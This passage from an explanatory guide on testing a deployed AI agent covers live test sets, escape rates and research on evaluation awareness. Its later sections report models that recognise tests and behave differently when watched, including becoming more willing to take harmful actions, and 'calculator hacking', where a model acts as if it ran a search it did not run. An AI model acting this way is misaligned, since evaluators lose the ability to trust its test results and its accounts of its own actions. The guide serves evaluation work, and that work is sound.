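A team can also run a fixed set of tests on the live system every day. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, did this with 78 questions. The model scored 58.4% over the first ten days, 59.2% over the next ten and 57.1% over the last ten. The standard error on each comparison was 1.8 points, so none of the changes was significant. NinjaHawk tried 2,336 questions to find those 78, because the model got about 97% of them always right or always wrong. Even so, the 78 questions can reliably detect only falls of about five points or more, and exam questions wouldn't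 reveal a fault that appears after an hour's break.

### Turning a live failure into a test

Anthropic recommends sorting through user feedback constantly and reading a sample of traces every week. According to hamel.dev, reviewers should note anything that makes the product less useful, even if the model isn't at fault, and look for causes only after deciding which problems to fix. Many of these problems are simple bugs that the team can fix without building an automated grader.

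If a failure needs a test, the work required depends partly on the grader. A code check may need only a few examples that should pass and a few that should fail. For a model judge, hamel.dev recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples of each type of failure, with most of them reserved for checking the judge against a person's labels.

Suppose a customer complains that the airline agent refused to cancel a booking she had made 22 hours earlier. The trace shows that the booking system had recorded the time in Honolulu, while the agent's clock was set to New York, so the booking looked 28 hours old. This is the time-zone fault described earlier, which no test against the existing database can reveal. The team should add a test at the cheapest layer that reproduces the failure:

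- If the tool returns the time without its zone, an ordinary unit test of the tool is enough.
- If the tool gives the zone and the model ignores it, the team needs a behavioural test that starts from that tool result.
- If the model makes the mistake only after a long conversation about two trips, the team needs an end-to-end test.

### The escape rate

The escape rate measures how often users find failures before the team does:

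escape rate = failures first found by users ÷ all failures found

It is more useful when the team sorts the failures by the cheapest layer that can reproduce them. Here are invented figures for three months:

| Cheapest layer that reproduces the failure | First found by the team | First found by users | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mocked model | 18 | 2 | 10% |
| Behavioural | 12 | 4 | 25% |
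| End-to-end | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| Live system only | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| All | 36 | 14 | 28% |

The end-to-end layer is the weakest of the three test layers, because six of its ten failures reached production before the team found them. The team should read those six next. If four of them involve customers with two bookings and no test has such a customer, the team should write new tasks instead of running the old ones more often. The escape rate is only a rough guide with so few failures, since six out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

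The escape rate can also improve without any benefit to customers. If the team records 20 more trivial faults before release, the overall rate falls from 28% to 20%. It also falls if customers report fewer of the failures they encounter. Counting serious failures separately helps limit the effect of trivial faults, and reading randomly chosen traces helps find failures that customers didn't report.

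### How often models recognise tests

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how recognisable OpenAI's tests are. They gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In each group of tests, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the records as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The test records are therefore easy to recognise, but this doesn't show that the model noticed it was being tested while it was working.

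Another measure is how often a model mentions being tested without anyone asking. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10–15% of behavioural audits, up from 1–3% for earlier models. A fall in this rate isn't necessarily reassuring. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude:

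| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that they could use the internal activity of six open-weight models to tell test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts showed no sign that the model had recognised the test. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

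### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence is mixed on how models behave when they detect a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic made Sonnet 4.5 less likely to mention being tested, and the model sometimes became more likely to take harmful actions. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, report that some models become more willing to follow harmful requests when they detect a test, perhaps because nothing real seems to be at stake. Tests can therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing statements about being tested had little effect on the answers.

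A model can behave differently in tests even when its reasoning doesn't mention them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a certain kind of label to their code more often in tests. After the researchers removed every detected mention of testing from the main model's reasoning, it still added the label 7.0 percentage points more often in tests than in real use. In a smaller model, the gap was 65.3 points. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the figures don't measure how often such a difference arises on its own.

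Most of this research is about harmful or deceptive behaviour, so it is less clear whether recognising a test affects routine steps such as asking before a cancellation. An airline can check by comparing its agent's behaviour in tests and in live use. If the agent asks first in all 100 trials of a test but in only 90% of live cancellations, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The agent may be recognising the test, or the live cases may be harder. Running the live cases as tests would help to separate these explanations.

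### Are short scenarios easier to recognise?

Real conversations tend to be messier than behavioural tests, which often start at the point where the agent has to make a decision, with a customer called U1, tidy records and one clearly worded request.

The available evidence suggests that models recognise tests more by the form of the task than by its length. Williams and colleagues read the reasoning behind GPT-5.2's classifications and found that the main clues were exam-style questions and requests for a file called `solution.py`. The model recognised both long coding tasks from SWE-bench and short mathematics problems as tests about 100% of the time.

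Donnelly and colleagues counted how often the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B wrote in its reasoning that it had been given a test question. It did so in 34.5% to 44.5% of responses on three sets of exam-like questions, and in 2.0% and 4.5% on two sets of agent tasks. But the rate was also only 4.0% on a set of short writing instructions. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that recognition of a test depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the surrounding scenario was.

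None of these comparisons varies only task length, so they don't rule out an effect of length. For the airline, it is easy to replace "U1" with a realistic customer id and to use requests a customer might plausibly make.

### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues went further and built their tests from real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had a new model write the next reply, and graded that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. This closely resembles a behavioural test that uses a real customer's history instead of an invented one. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12% of these replayed conversations as tests, close to the rate for real conversations.

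The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual set of prompts, chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7 of the 13.

Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model was about as accurate overall as using the replays. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error seems to come from differences between the test and live set-ups.

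Replaying an agent's work is also difficult because its tools depend on records that may have changed since. For OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. A judge model then compared each simulated run with the real one and had to identify the real one. At first it picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original trace, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services.

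OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) that it had begun using replays alongside its other pre-release checks. A team with no live traffic can start from public conversations. Predictions based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data.

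The airline could take 300 recent conversations in which a customer asked to cancel, and cut each one just before the old agent either asked for confirmation or cancelled. It would restore the database to its state at that moment and let the new agent make the next decision. At the earlier price of $0.04 a trial, this would cost $12. The replays can't show how customers would respond to the new agent, because the old one shaped the conversations. Like any random sample of traces, they will also miss most rare failures, so the airline still needs hand-written tests for rare but expensive mistakes.
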